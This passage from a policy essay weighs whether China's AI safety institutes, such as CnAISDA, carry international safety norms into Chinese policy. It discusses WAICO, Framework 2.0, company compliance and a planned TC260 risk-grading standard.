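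Graylin describes two views of WAICO. The first is that China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. The second is that WAICO could work with a UN fund that has similar aims. He thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do. Thome is more cautious and writes that little is known about the organisation. Its founders make up about 15 per cent of UN members, well below the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to spread by itself. WAICO has also not yet published a safety standard that others could adopt.

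### Timing, wording and cost

Timing gives some support to the theory that institutes carry norms. Yao, Xue and Zeng, who all had extensive foreign contacts, warned publicly about catastrophic risks before China's top leaders did. The ambassador's speech of July 2023 weakens this evidence because it suggests that the foreign ministry was already interested when the main international dialogues began. The founding of CnAISDA fits the entry-ticket theory better, since it was launched at a summit after months of rumours. A technical event seems to explain the incident channel better than either theory does.

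Framework 2.0 is the hardest case for the entry-ticket theory to explain. The Cyberspace Administration released it during China's annual cybersecurity week. A week later, at the UN General Assembly, Chinese diplomats promoted a plan for spreading the use of AI. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework was mainly for Chinese officials and developers. It had an official English translation, so it was also meant for foreign readers, but a government that cared only about appearances would probably have released it at the General Assembly.

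The wording of official texts gives less support to the carrier theory. The texts contain general phrases that Chinese officials were already using, such as "human control" and "risk warning", but nothing as distinctive as the categories of attackers that the Shanghai laboratory borrowed. Officials left out the threshold, which would have identified a foreign source.

There is little evidence in any country that governments or companies have given up much to follow the norms. The Shanghai government funds a laboratory that tests Chinese models and publishes their weaknesses, which goes beyond paying for travel and events. No Chinese company is publicly known to have delayed a model because it crossed a safety threshold, and a delay could have other causes. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models.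 A company that held back a model because of such limits could appear to be following the Seoul pledge.

### Compliance and influence

The people Graylin spoke to treat safety as a matter of compliance. If they are typical of Chinese companies, years of dialogues and joint statements seem to have done little to change what developers there want.

But a company that does only what the rules require will test for biological weapons once a rule requires it. In such a system, an institute has to persuade the committee that writes the standard, where its staff may already have seats, rather than engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba. Under China's rules on generative AI, companies built filters and banks of test questions for political content because regulators demanded them, whatever their engineers thought of the policy.

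Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that CnAISDA's supporters had gained political capital but had not yet turned it into domestic policy. The national standard that came into force that November supports their assessment because it omits both weapons and loss of control. Framework 2.0 covers both but is not binding. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in speeches.

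The institutes' best opportunity is probably the risk-grading standard that TC260 began to organise in September 2025. If it requires companies to test models for weapons and loss-of-control risks, and specifies what they must do when a model gets the highest grade, part of the Seoul norm will have become an obligation in China. The committee's AI safety group, which Zhou Bowen chairs, could help bring this about. Companies will comply just as carefully if the standard mainly sorts products by industry and number of users, but the threshold for action will then still exist only in the framework of Zhou's laboratory.
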